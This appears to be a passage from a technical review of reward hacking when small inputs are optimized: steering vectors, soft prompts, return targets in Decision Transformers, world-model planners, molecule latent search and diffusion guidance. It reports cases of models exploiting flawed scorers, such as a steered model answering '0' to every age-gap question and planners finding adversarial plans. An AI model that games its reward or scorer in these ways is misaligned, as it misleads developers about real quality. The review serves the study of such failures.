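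The vectors reached 104.6% of the tuned model's gain on the text reward and 103.6% on PickScore, which are gains of about 0.35 and 1.6 points. The tuned models used LoRA updates of 18.8 million numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that vectors beat training every weight. Twenty-five raters preferred the steered images to the frozen model's 65% of the time for the text reward and 62% for PickScore. They preferred the steered images to the LoRA-tuned models' 52% of the time for both rewards, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

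A constant vector can improve the spelling of different words because the frozen layers combine it with each prompt. Meral and colleagues tested this with vectors they had fitted to imitate the tuned models. When the image part of the network took its text information from an unsteered copy, only 20.5% of the gain on text and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore remained.

Ordinary inputs had much less effect than the fitted vectors. Adding "with clear, legible text" to the prompt raised the text score by 0.011, while the fitted vectors raised it by 0.324. In earlier work, a single fitted prompt token recovered only 7% to 32% of the gains of similar tuned models. When the task was to draw six fictional people the model had never seen, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%.

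### Whether small signals reproduce reward hacking

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers leaves more room for reward hacking than grading it against an answer key, because the majority can be wrong. Vakada and colleagues therefore audited what their vectors had learned on other tests. One set of questions about images included 49 that asked for the age gap between two people in a photograph. The frozen model usually replied that it couldn't tell. The steered model answered "0" all 49 times and was right once.

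The problem was larger in a test on audio recordings, where about two-thirds of the improvement came from questions that asked how many words contained a certain kind of sound. Accuracy rose from 40.5% to 55.6% on those 153 questions and from 60.4% to 61.9% on the other 847. The researchers found no sign of real phonetic analysis in the responses and suspect that the model had learned to give lower counts, which were more often correct in this test. About 100,000 trained numbers were therefore enough to produce behaviour that looks like an exploit. The audit didn't cover the fully trained models, so it can't show whether they learned the same shortcuts.

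Xu and colleagues tested their models on following instructions, a skill they hadn't rewarded. Average scores changed by −1 to +4 points with soft prompts and −2 to +4 with full training. On AMC, a set of competition problems, full training lowered the 4-billion-weight model's average accuracy from 22.8% to 9.8%, while soft prompts raised it to 38.1%. The untrained starting text alone gave 35.2%, so most of the soft prompts' advantage came from its wording. On the larger model, full training scored higher, at 47.5% compared with 32.4% for soft prompts.

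The image study has the most direct evidence that small signals can reproduce the side effects of weight training. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to imitate a model that others had tuned for PickScore, then compared the imitation and the tuned model with the original generator.

| Measure | LoRA-tuned model | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on PickScore, the optimized score | 1.560 | 1.416 |
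| Gain on HPSv2.1, another preference model | 0.0407 | 0.0393 |
| Gain on ImageReward, another preference model | 0.388 | 0.400 |
| Colour variation, as a share of the original | 55% | 54% |
| Variety between images for one prompt, as a share of the original | 52% | 52% |

Both versions lost nearly half of the original's colour variation and variety. A model tuned without a KL penalty lost more, keeping only 38% of the colour variation, and the vectors fitted to that model reproduced the greater loss. PickScore did not prevent these losses, but they are not reward hacking as defined here. Two preference models that nobody had optimized also gave higher scores, and raters preferred the images with fitted vectors to the original's in 64% of comparisons.

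These measurements come from vectors trained to copy a tuned model. For vectors trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, the user study was the main check beyond the reward. None of the four studies optimized both a small signal and the weights against a preference model until true quality fell, so they don't settle whether input search finds the same exploits as optimizing the weights.

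An experiment based on the one by Gao and colleagues could test whether a conditioning input can reproduce an exploit learned by training the weights. Researchers would train a language model's weights against a small proxy until the gold score had clearly fallen, then fit a soft prompt and a set of steering vectors to imitate the damaged model. If the gold score also fell for the imitations, the prompt and vectors could produce the exploit. The researchers would also optimize new prompts and vectors directly against the proxy, and compare gold scores at equal proxy scores. If the fitted prompts and vectors reproduced the damage but the optimized ones didn't, that would mean an input could produce the exploit but the search was too weak to find it.

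## What happens when an agent is asked for a higher return than its data contain

A return target is the easiest conditioning input to search over, because it is a single number and the obvious way to search is to raise it. Marks's case for conditioning assumes that the target is no higher than the returns the agent has already achieved. Developers often want a higher return, since the best attempt on record may fall far short of expert performance.

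### How a return-conditioned agent works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the agent that most later work modifies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take recorded attempts at a task, called trajectories, and label every step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. If an attempt earned rewards of 2, 0 and 5, the labels are 7, 5 and 5.
2. Train a transformer to predict each recorded action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go.
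3. At the start of a new attempt, give the agent a target, such as 7, along with the starting state.
4. Subtract each reward as it arrives. If the first action earns 2, the next target is 5.

Other methods for learning from fixed records usually train a value function, which predicts future reward, and then favour the actions it rates highly. That can exploit the function's errors, so these methods need safeguards that keep the agent close to its data. Chen and colleagues conjectured that their agent did well without such safeguards because it never optimizes against a learned function. Marks reasoned similarly about cat pictures.

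Decision Transformer was tested on four Atari games after training on 1% of another agent's recorded play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, it reached 268 on Breakout, compared with 139 for plain imitation of the same data and 211 for CQL, a leading value-based method. On Qbert it reached only 15, compared with 104 for CQL. Achieved returns rose with the target on every task. In Seaquest, targets above the best recorded episode's return still helped, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agent can sometimes extrapolate. But its Seaquest score was only 2.5, so the data came from very weak play and left a lot of room for improvement.

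### When the target has little effect

Later researchers found that the target often controls the agent poorly. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), Tanaka, Abe and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. The agent earned much more than whatever return they requested, so the remaining target (the return-to-go) ended far below zero. In the network's first attention layer, most of the attention went to states and very little to the returns-to-go.

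The redesigned network processes the targets separately and has to use information from them when it processes each state and action. On a scale from 0 (the lowest target) to 100 (the highest), the average error for the four-legged robot fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The error fell by about 45% across 12 robot datasets and by about two-thirds across four Atari games, though on one robot dataset it hardly improved (36.9 to 36.3). All of these targets lay within the range of the recorded returns, so an agent can miss even a target that requires no extrapolation.

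Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several earlier models behaved almost identically at every target on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their method adds a critic, a value function that estimates how much reward will follow an action. During training, the method penalizes the model whenever a higher target leads it to an action the critic rates lower. Across nine datasets, the average gap between requested and achieved scores was 21.4 points for the Decision Transformer, 18.6 for the redesign by Tanaka and colleagues and 9.0 for the new method. With the new method, higher targets made the HalfCheetah robot run faster.

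### When performance collapses beyond the data

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compares the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the target. It uses three sets of recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. One came from a moderately skilled agent, one mixed that agent's attempts with an expert's, and one contained the attempts of an agent that was still learning.

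RvS handled excessive targets on the first two datasets. On the practice record, where most attempts were poor, its performance rose with the target up to roughly the best recorded return, then dropped sharply. The Decision Transformer stayed stable on all three.

The researchers suspected that a transformer can give an unfamiliar target little attention, while the simpler network can't separate the target from the state. To test this, they merged the state and target into a single token in the Decision Transformer. The modified agent followed its target more closely, but its performance fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data. So the low attention that Tanaka and colleagues set out to correct may protect the agent. Stable performance at extreme targets is therefore weak evidence of extrapolation, because the target may no longer affect the agent's actions.

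As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose sampling high-return trajectories more often during training. For RvS, they also train on altered copies of the top 5% of trajectories. In these copies, a random addition raises the initial target to at least the highest return in the data, while the correct actions stay the same. This trains the agent to respond to an excessive target by acting roughly as in the best attempts.

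On a scale where 100 is expert performance, this raised RvS's average score across nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5 when the researchers requested expert-level returns. The largest gain was on the HalfCheetah practice record, from −0.4 to 40.4. The Decision Transformer's score rose from 66.7 to 71.9 with only the new sampling. Developers could instead cap the target at the highest recorded return, but that isn't always the best setting. On one walker dataset, the original RvS did best at 80% of the maximum.

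### When a high return came from luck

Return conditioning treats the actions that preceded a high return as a good way to get one. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The data contain each choice equally often. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that exact conditioning produces:

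$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the data take action $a$ in state $s$, $P(g\mid s,a)$ is how often that action led to return $g$, and $P(g\mid s)$ is how often $g$ followed from that state overall. For a target of 10,

$$\pi(\text{gamble}\mid 10)=\frac{0.5\times 0.01}{0.5\times 0.01+0.5\times 0}=1$$

With a target of 10, the agent always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, less than the 0.55 that the recorded mixture of choices earned. It would still always gamble if only one in every thousand recorded choices were a gamble, because the safe action never pays 10. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. With a target of 1, the agent always chooses the safe action. A return of 5 never occurs in the data, so for that target the formula gives 0/0 and the agent's choice depends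 on how its network generalizes.

Russo's result that success conditioning never lowers the success rate still holds here. If success means receiving 10, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5% to 1% but lowers the average return by more than 80%.

In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target return makes the agent reliably choose the better action. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1, and the data contain the good action only 10% of the time. Conditioned on a return of 1, the agent takes each action half the time, because the two are equally common among the cases with that return. Its average return is 0.5, which is better than the 0.18 in the data but well below the 0.9 it would get by always choosing the good action.

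*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that an agent can reliably achieve a target only if conditioning on it leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. The target of 10 fails this test because the gamble always wins in the trajectories that earned 10. The paper's method, ESPER, learns to group trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its group. In the example, every gamble would be labeled 0.1 and every safe choice 1, so an agent given the highest available target would choose the safe action.

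The tests of ESPER used a gambling task with one safe action and two gambles, Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average result, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
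| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The usual test environments had hidden this problem, because Atari games and simulated robots behave almost the same way each time an agent repeats its actions.

### When return conditioning finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, return conditioning recovers the best policy under four conditions. The environment must be deterministic after the starting state, the data must include the target return from every starting state, the target must equal the best return achievable from that state, and the agent must subtract each reward it receives from the target.

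They also give a limit for environments that are nearly deterministic. Let $H$ be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the data, from any starting state, that achieves the target. Then

$$\text{average target}-\text{average return}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

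For a 10-step task with $\epsilon=0.001$, a target that half the data achieve gives a shortfall of at most 0.4. If only 1% of the data achieve it, the limit is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. A target higher than any return in the data has $\alpha=0$, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Even in a deterministic environment, the method can miss a better policy whose parts are all in the data. Suppose one trajectory earns 5 and then 2, another earns 1 and then 5, and both pass through the same middle state. The best plan earns 5 twice, for a total of 10. If a developer requests 7, the agent earns 5, the remaining target becomes 2, and the agent repeats the second step that earned 2. A request for 10 is higher than the return of either trajectory in the data.

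Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, solve this by dropping the subtraction. At every step, their agent aims for the highest return-to-go that the data contain from its current state. In the example, it aims for 7, then for 5, and earns 10. An agent can therefore earn more than any trajectory in its data, even though the data contain each return it aims for. This simple version of the rule suits predictable environments. In the gambling example, it would pick the gamble because that has the highest recorded return, 10.

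### When a high target becomes an exploit

None of these failures is reward hacking, because an exploit has to keep the proxy score high. When RvS collapses or a Decision Transformer takes risky actions, the measured reward falls too, so a developer who checks the score will notice.

A high target return can produce an exploit if a flawed scorer supplied the return labels and the data already contain outputs that it scored too highly. The agent is then working as intended, because it has learned which outputs receive the highest scores, and some of those are exploits.

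How often they appear depends heavily on the target. Suppose that honest outputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One output in 10,000 is an exploit, and exploits' scores have a mean of 4 and the same spread. Bayes' rule gives the share of exploits among outputs with a given score:

| Requested score | Share of exploits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
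| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 94% |

The best of 10,000 honest outputs would score about 3.9, so the risk is concentrated in targets near or above that score. A percentile target is much safer here because exploits can make up at most 0.2% of the top 5%.

An agent might also extrapolate to an exploit that its data don't contain. If longer answers scored higher throughout the training data, a request for an unprecedented score might produce an answer longer than any in the data. A scorer that overrates length would then reward the extra length.

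Yang and Zhang prove that if the data cover every possible action, the agent's choice approaches the action their critic rates highest as the target return grows without limit. An extreme target thus brings back the optimization against a learned function that Chen and colleagues had avoided.

Yang and Zhang regard this as a safe fallback because the alternative may be erratic behaviour. Their results so far support this view. With high targets, their agent averaged 95 across the nine datasets, compared with 76 for the Decision Transformer. The simulator computed those scores, so serious exploitation of the critic's errors would have lowered them. The results would be less reassuring if a preference model had supplied both the critic's training rewards and the final scores, because the same errors could then affect both.

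### Language models conditioned on preference scores

Developers can train language models in the same way, with a preference model's score in place of the return. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored existing responses for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They rescaled the scores for each quality to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, wrote them into the prompt to one decimal place, and trained Llama-2 7B to reproduce the response. The procedure took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several rewards.

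Requesting higher scores produced higher scores, and the researchers saw potential to extrapolate. But in normal use, their formula turns a user's priorities into requests that never exceed the training maximum. They also graded the results with the same kind of preference models that supply the training labels, so a response that those models scored too highly would have counted as an improvement.

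One stage of the training could make such responses more common. The model generates 20,000 new responses to requests for near-maximum scores, the preference models grade them, and training continues on those that score above the 70th percentile on at least one quality. An exploit that the model produced by chance could therefore enter the training data with a high score, and the model would then be more likely to repeat it when asked for high scores.

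In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Standard training on such pairs always favours the better response, but they used each pair twice. If the scores were 9 and 8, training favoured the first response when the prompt asked for a 9 and the second when it asked for an 8. After training, they asked the model for a 10 by default, which was rare in the data but within the scale.

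One test used a model with 7 billion weights on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. After adjustment for answer length, the model won 31.2% of comparisons when asked for a score of 10, 28.7% when asked for an 8 and 25.6% when asked for a 6. A model with standard training won 24.4% when asked for a 10, so the gain didn't come from the wording of the request alone.

Requesting a 10 instead of a 6 raised the result by 8.7 points before the adjustment for answer length and 5.6 points after it, so longer answers may account for part of the apparent gain. The test also shares a weakness with the training data, since both rely on a language model's judgement. Six academic tests provide more independent evidence of a small gain, with the model averaging 54.5%, compared with 53.7% after standard training.

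Neither study shows reward hacking, and neither was a strong test for it. A better experiment would include some known exploits in the training data, request scores up to and beyond the maximum, and have people grade the answers. If human ratings fell while the preference score kept rising, requesting higher scores would have become a way to exploit the preference score.

### What a single number can search for

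A score written to one decimal place between −4 and 4 has 81 possible values, or about 6 bits of choice, while a 100-token text prompt has up to 1,600 bits. A developer could try all 81 scores and keep the best, and such a small search is unlikely to select for a scorer's random errors.

Each value can still change behaviour a great deal, because requesting a rare return can make the actions that earned it far more likely, whether they did so through skill, luck or cheating. The target sets only the level of reward, and the data determine which behaviours appear at that level. If an exploit and an honest answer both scored 9, no choice of target return can separate them.

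Searching over target returns therefore can't find some exploits. A target can't specify a particular string of gibberish, and raising it will rarely produce behaviour unlike anything in the data. Any search for the actions the critic scores highest happens earlier, when training adjusts the weights, and a large target only retrieves the result. Separate targets for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour would increase the information in the choice to about 19 bits, while a latent goal can contain hundreds of numbers, all adjustable by an optimizer.

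## When a planner chooses latent goals by their predicted value

An agent learns through practice to reach latent goals, such as an encoded picture of a closed drawer. A planner can then search for the goals that a learned network scores highest. The search may select goals that the agent never practised and that the network has never scored correctly.

### Planning through intermediate goals

A goal-conditioned policy receives the current state $s$, a goal $g$ and the number of steps left, and outputs an action. Its value function $V$ predicts how close to the goal the policy will get in that time. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) defines the value as minus the predicted final distance. A value of 0 means the policy is expected to reach the goal exactly, and −3 means it is expected to end up 3 units away.

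These policies handle nearby goals well but tend to be greedy about distant ones. In one test, an agent starts inside a U-shaped wall with its goal just beyond the wall, so it first has to move away from the goal. The planner divides the trip into four legs by choosing three intermediate goals, 25 steps apart. It chooses them to minimize the largest predicted shortfall on any leg. Minimizing the total instead would favor legs with shortfalls of 0, 0, 0 and 1 over four legs with shortfalls of 0.3 each, even though the first plan contains a leg that will probably fail.

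The states in this test are colour images of 48 by 48 pixels, so three goals contain 20,736 numbers. Very few combinations of those numbers give a picture of the room. The value function was trained only on real pictures, so its predictions for anything else are extrapolations.

To narrow the search, Nasiriany and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on images from the environment. Its encoder compresses an image into 16 numbers, its decoder $\psi$ turns such a code $z$ back into an image, and training encourages the codes of real images to follow a standard normal distribution $p$. The planner then searches over 48 numbers and minimizes

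$$\big\lVert \vec V\big(s,\psi(z_1),\dots,\psi(z_K),g\big)\big\rVert_\infty\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(z_k)$$

The first term is the largest shortfall on any of the $K+1$ legs. The second penalizes improbable codes and grows with a code's squared distance from the origin. The search uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 1,000 sets of goals, fits a new distribution to the best 5%, and repeats this 15 times.

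When the researchers searched over pixels directly, the planner found images that could have good predicted values but clearly did not depict any possible state of the room. The agent performed far worse than with the latent search, and the researchers concluded that the planner was exploiting the value function. This is both a scorer failure and a generator failure, because the value function scores the image wrongly and the policy then receives a goal unlike any it has practised.

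The pixel search dropped both the latent space and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. In a separate test, a larger $\lambda$ made the chosen goals more probable but their predicted values worse, and the agent did best at an intermediate setting. Within the latent space, CEM achieved a lower objective than four gradient-based optimizers, and the agent performed better with CEM's plans. At this budget, a more thorough search was not harmful once the space excluded most invalid goals.

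### Adversarial plans in world models

A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes certain actions, and many recent ones make these predictions in a latent space. The planner encodes a picture of the goal, then searches for the action sequence whose predicted final state is closest to that encoding. It is now searching over actions instead of goals, but the model is still frozen, and its errors can still make a bad sequence score well.

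Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. In their main tests, CEM sampled 300 plans of 25 actions in each of 30 iterations, and they executed its current plan in a simulator after every iteration. They then took the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of those problems that its final plan fails.

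In Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The table gives the results for three released world models and two planners, CEM and MPPI. MPPI averages the sampled plans and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

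| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
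| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

A planner could lose a few problems by chance, because each gets 30 opportunities to count as solved. But on all 82 Wall and Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one. The rate also leaves out problems that no iteration solved, where the planner may have been wrong from the start.

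The high rates on Wall with DINO-WM come from an error in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model therefore underestimates how far an action moves the agent, and the adversarial plans exploit this with actions that are too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. A search can thus turn one data error into many failures even when, as here, the model's average error on held-out data looks normal.

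The model's own predictions were almost no help in detecting bad plans. On Wall, the predicted cost separated adversarial plans from successful ones about as well as random guessing. For nearly all the adversarial plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as real images are, because the planner had optimized it to look like the goal.

### Clipping actions and reading them back

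Clipping every sampled action to the range in the training data reduced CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, the rate fell from 7% to 1%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions in Cube were outside the range before clipping, so the planner was mostly combining ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

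Tian and colleagues propose a round-trip check, which tests whether a plan's actions agree with its own predicted states. It works in three steps:

1. The world model predicts one latent state $\hat z_t$ for every block of five actions.
2. A small network $h$, trained on recorded transitions, takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them.
3. The planner adds a penalty for the difference between this estimate and the sum $s(a_t)$ of the actions it actually planned.

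With $N$ blocks and a predicted cost $\hat c(a)$, the planner minimizes

$$\hat c(a)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big\lVert h(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2$$

The check uses the sum of the actions because their order is often impossible to recover. An agent that moves right and then up can end in the same place as one that moves up and then right. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average did.

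The table shows how often CEM's plan succeeded when the agent executed it without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, after 30 iterations | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM with clipped actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| CEM, stopped at its best iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and left the world model unchanged. It raised success most for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. Agents that replan can recover from a bad plan, so the check helped them less. Their success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall.

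The check brought no significant gain for the six planners with adversarial rates of 8% or less, and success with JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 67% to 52%. Even with the check, doubling the number of iterations on Wall lowered success from 76% to 65%. The planner optimizes the penalty along with the cost, so a longer search can presumably find plans that score well on both and still fail.

### Keeping the search near recorded behaviour

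Other methods restrict the planner's search. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example in which CEM found a plan with a lower latent cost than an expert's (4.40 against 4.75), but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's. The paper's planner starts from actions suggested by a network trained on recorded behaviour, improves them by gradient descent, and then projects them into the range the environment allows. It also adds a second score, which compares the goal with the physical state that a decoder estimates from the predicted latent state.

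Across four tasks, this raised average success from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8%. In a smaller test with 50 trials per task, CEM reached 77.0%, the new planner reached 91.0% without the second score, and the full method reached 96.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the starting point, the optimizer and the projection, which Pham and Bera did not test separately. The results for clipping on Cube suggest that projection alone would not have been enough.

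The starting point may matter a lot. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) replaces the search with a network that infers the next action directly from the current state and the goal. The network matched or beat the cross-entropy method (CEM) in seven of eight settings, using less than a hundredth of the compute for planning.

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, keep the search but move it to a different input. They train a policy that converts random noise into short action sequences like those in its data. Their planner then searches for noise whose resulting actions have a high predicted value. Across 30 sets of recorded behaviour, the average success rates were:

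| Search | Success |
|---|---|
| None, using the policy's own actions | 28.0% |
| CEM over actions | 10.0% |
| CEM over noise | 40.2% |
| Full method, an evolutionary search over noise | 52.1% |

Searching over actions was worse than not searching. Hu and Xu attribute this to actions unlike the recorded ones, for which the predicted values are unreliable. Searching over noise is less likely to reach such actions because the policy rarely produces them. This protection depends on the noise staying typical, and searches over image generators can also violate that condition.

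An earlier method has an explicit penalty for improbable plans. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, represent every three steps of behaviour by one of 512 codes. A second network learns the probability $p(z\mid s)$ of a sequence of $M$ codes from the current state $s$. The planner maximizes

$$\text{predicted return}+\alpha\ln\min\{p(z\mid s),\,\beta^M\}$$

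If a sequence is more probable than the threshold $\beta^M$, the second term is constant, so its ranking among such sequences depends only on predicted return. Below the threshold, each 2.7-fold drop in probability lowers the score by $\alpha$, which the researchers set higher than the largest possible return. Unlike in Marks's exponential weighting, no return can make up for a probability far below the threshold.

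On simulated walking and running tasks, thresholds $\beta$ between 0.002 and 0.1 worked. With $\beta=10^{-5}$, the predicted return dominated and performance fell by 30.2%. With $\beta=0.5$, the planner mostly picked the most likely behaviour and performance fell by 20.2%. Performance fell most, by 37.9%, when the planner kept the penalty but drew candidate codes at random instead of from the learned probabilities. Five codes allow about 35 trillion combinations, most of them probably implausible, and a penalty helps little if the candidates include almost no sensible plans.

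### Searching for molecules in a latent space

Chemists use the same kind of search to design molecules. A VAE learns to encode known molecules as vectors, and an optimizer looks for vectors that decode to molecules with better properties. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) introduced the method and warned of "dead areas" in the latent space, where vectors decode to strings that don't describe any molecule.

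Searches tend to end up in these areas. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next points. Fewer than 5% of the chosen points decoded to plausible molecules, even under a loose test that required only a valid string of reasonable length. They then trained a classifier to predict which points would pass and made the search favour those, after which more than 80% passed. The constraint also improved the search on one measure, raising the average score of the new molecules from the 36th to the 92nd percentile of the training data.

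Even a valid molecule can be a bad result. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, used a generator that always produces valid molecules. Molecules scored higher if they dissolved more readily in oil than in water, and lower if they were hard to make or had large rings. The researchers followed the gradient of a network that predicts this score, then ran the best molecules through filters that reject unstable, reactive or impractical compounds.

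| Limit on the search | Best score | Share of top ten passing the filters | Best score among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Latent point must be probable | 3.0 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Decoder must be confident | 8.4 | 89% | 7.7 |

The unlimited search is a clear case of reward hacking, since it achieved the highest score but produced almost no usable molecules. Part of the problem was that the score favored making this property as high as possible, while chemists want it within a moderate range, as Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato point out.

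The second row uses the same idea as the penalty for improbable codes in Nasiriany and colleagues' planner. This limit kept the molecules usable but ruled out most of the improvement. The limit in the third row is based on how much the outputs of random variants of the decoder differ at a given point. It let the search move further from typical codes where the decoder was still reliable. In another test, on arithmetic expressions, 77% of the results were valid with no limit, 76% with the probability limit and 98% with the limit on decoder uncertainty. A code can therefore be probable under the normal distribution and still decode badly.

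Some autoencoders have dead areas closer to real molecules than others do. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) tested three autoencoders by adding noise to the codes of real molecules. One still produced valid molecules 90.5% of the time, while the other two did so 44.4% and 32.6% of the time. Retraining the latent space can thus remove some exploits that a penalty would otherwise have to block.

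Li, Vinh and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Route Latent Space for Synthesizable Molecular Design*, use a check similar to the round-trip check. They decode a latent vector into a recipe for making a molecule, encode the recipe again, and give less weight to vectors that change a lot in the process. A moderate penalty improved computed scores for binding to three proteins by about 12% on average, while a penalty ten times as strong restricted the search too much. Their method trains the network that proposes the vectors and freezes only the autoencoder, so it isn't purely an input search.

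### From predicted values to preference scores

The planners in these experiments searched against learned values, predicted returns or distances to a goal, and the molecule searches used chemical formulas or simulated binding. None used a preference model. Tian and colleagues expect planners to exploit learned reward models in the same way, but they did not test any, so extending these results to preference models relies on analogy.

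The analogy with language models is closer for molecules than for plans. A planner scores a predicted outcome, and its exploits rely on the difference between that prediction and the real outcome. A molecule generator, like a language model, produces the object that is scored. An exploit of a preference model would therefore look more like the oily molecules, which were real outputs whose scores were too high.

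This also affects which remedies carry over. A round-trip check penalizes a mismatch between an input and its predicted result. If a prompt tells a language model to repeat the question and the model does so, the check finds no mismatch, even if the preference model overrates repetition. Limits on improbable inputs would miss this prompt too, since it is an ordinary sentence. The planning researchers could also count failures by running every plan in a simulator, but counting a preference model's failures would require people to judge outputs throughout the search.

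## Guidance and noise optimization in image generators

Several searches over image generators optimize scores learned from human ratings, unlike the planners and most of the molecule searches. Exploits are also easier to recognize in images, because people can often see at a glance that a high-scoring picture is bad.

### How guidance steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with random noise. If $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise (independent draws from a normal distribution), the noisy version at step $t$ is

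$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for the clean picture to 0 for pure noise. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a new picture, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. The prediction, with its sign reversed and suitably scaled, is also an estimate of $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable.

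In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol proposed classifier guidance, which adds a push towards a requested class $y$. A separate classifier, trained on noisy pictures, estimates $p(y\mid x_t)$, and the sampler follows

$$\nabla\log p(x_t)+s\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

With $s=1$, this is Bayes' rule, and the sampler's target is the true distribution of pictures of class $y$. A larger $s$ favours pictures that the classifier gives a high probability of being class $y$. Suppose a model produces two pictures equally often, and the classifier gives them a 90% and a 60% probability of showing a cat. With $s=1$, the first picture should appear in 60% of the samples that show either one. With $s=10$, the ratio of 1.5 becomes $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, and the share rises to 98%. This is exponential weighting again, with $s\log p(y\mid x)$ as the reward.

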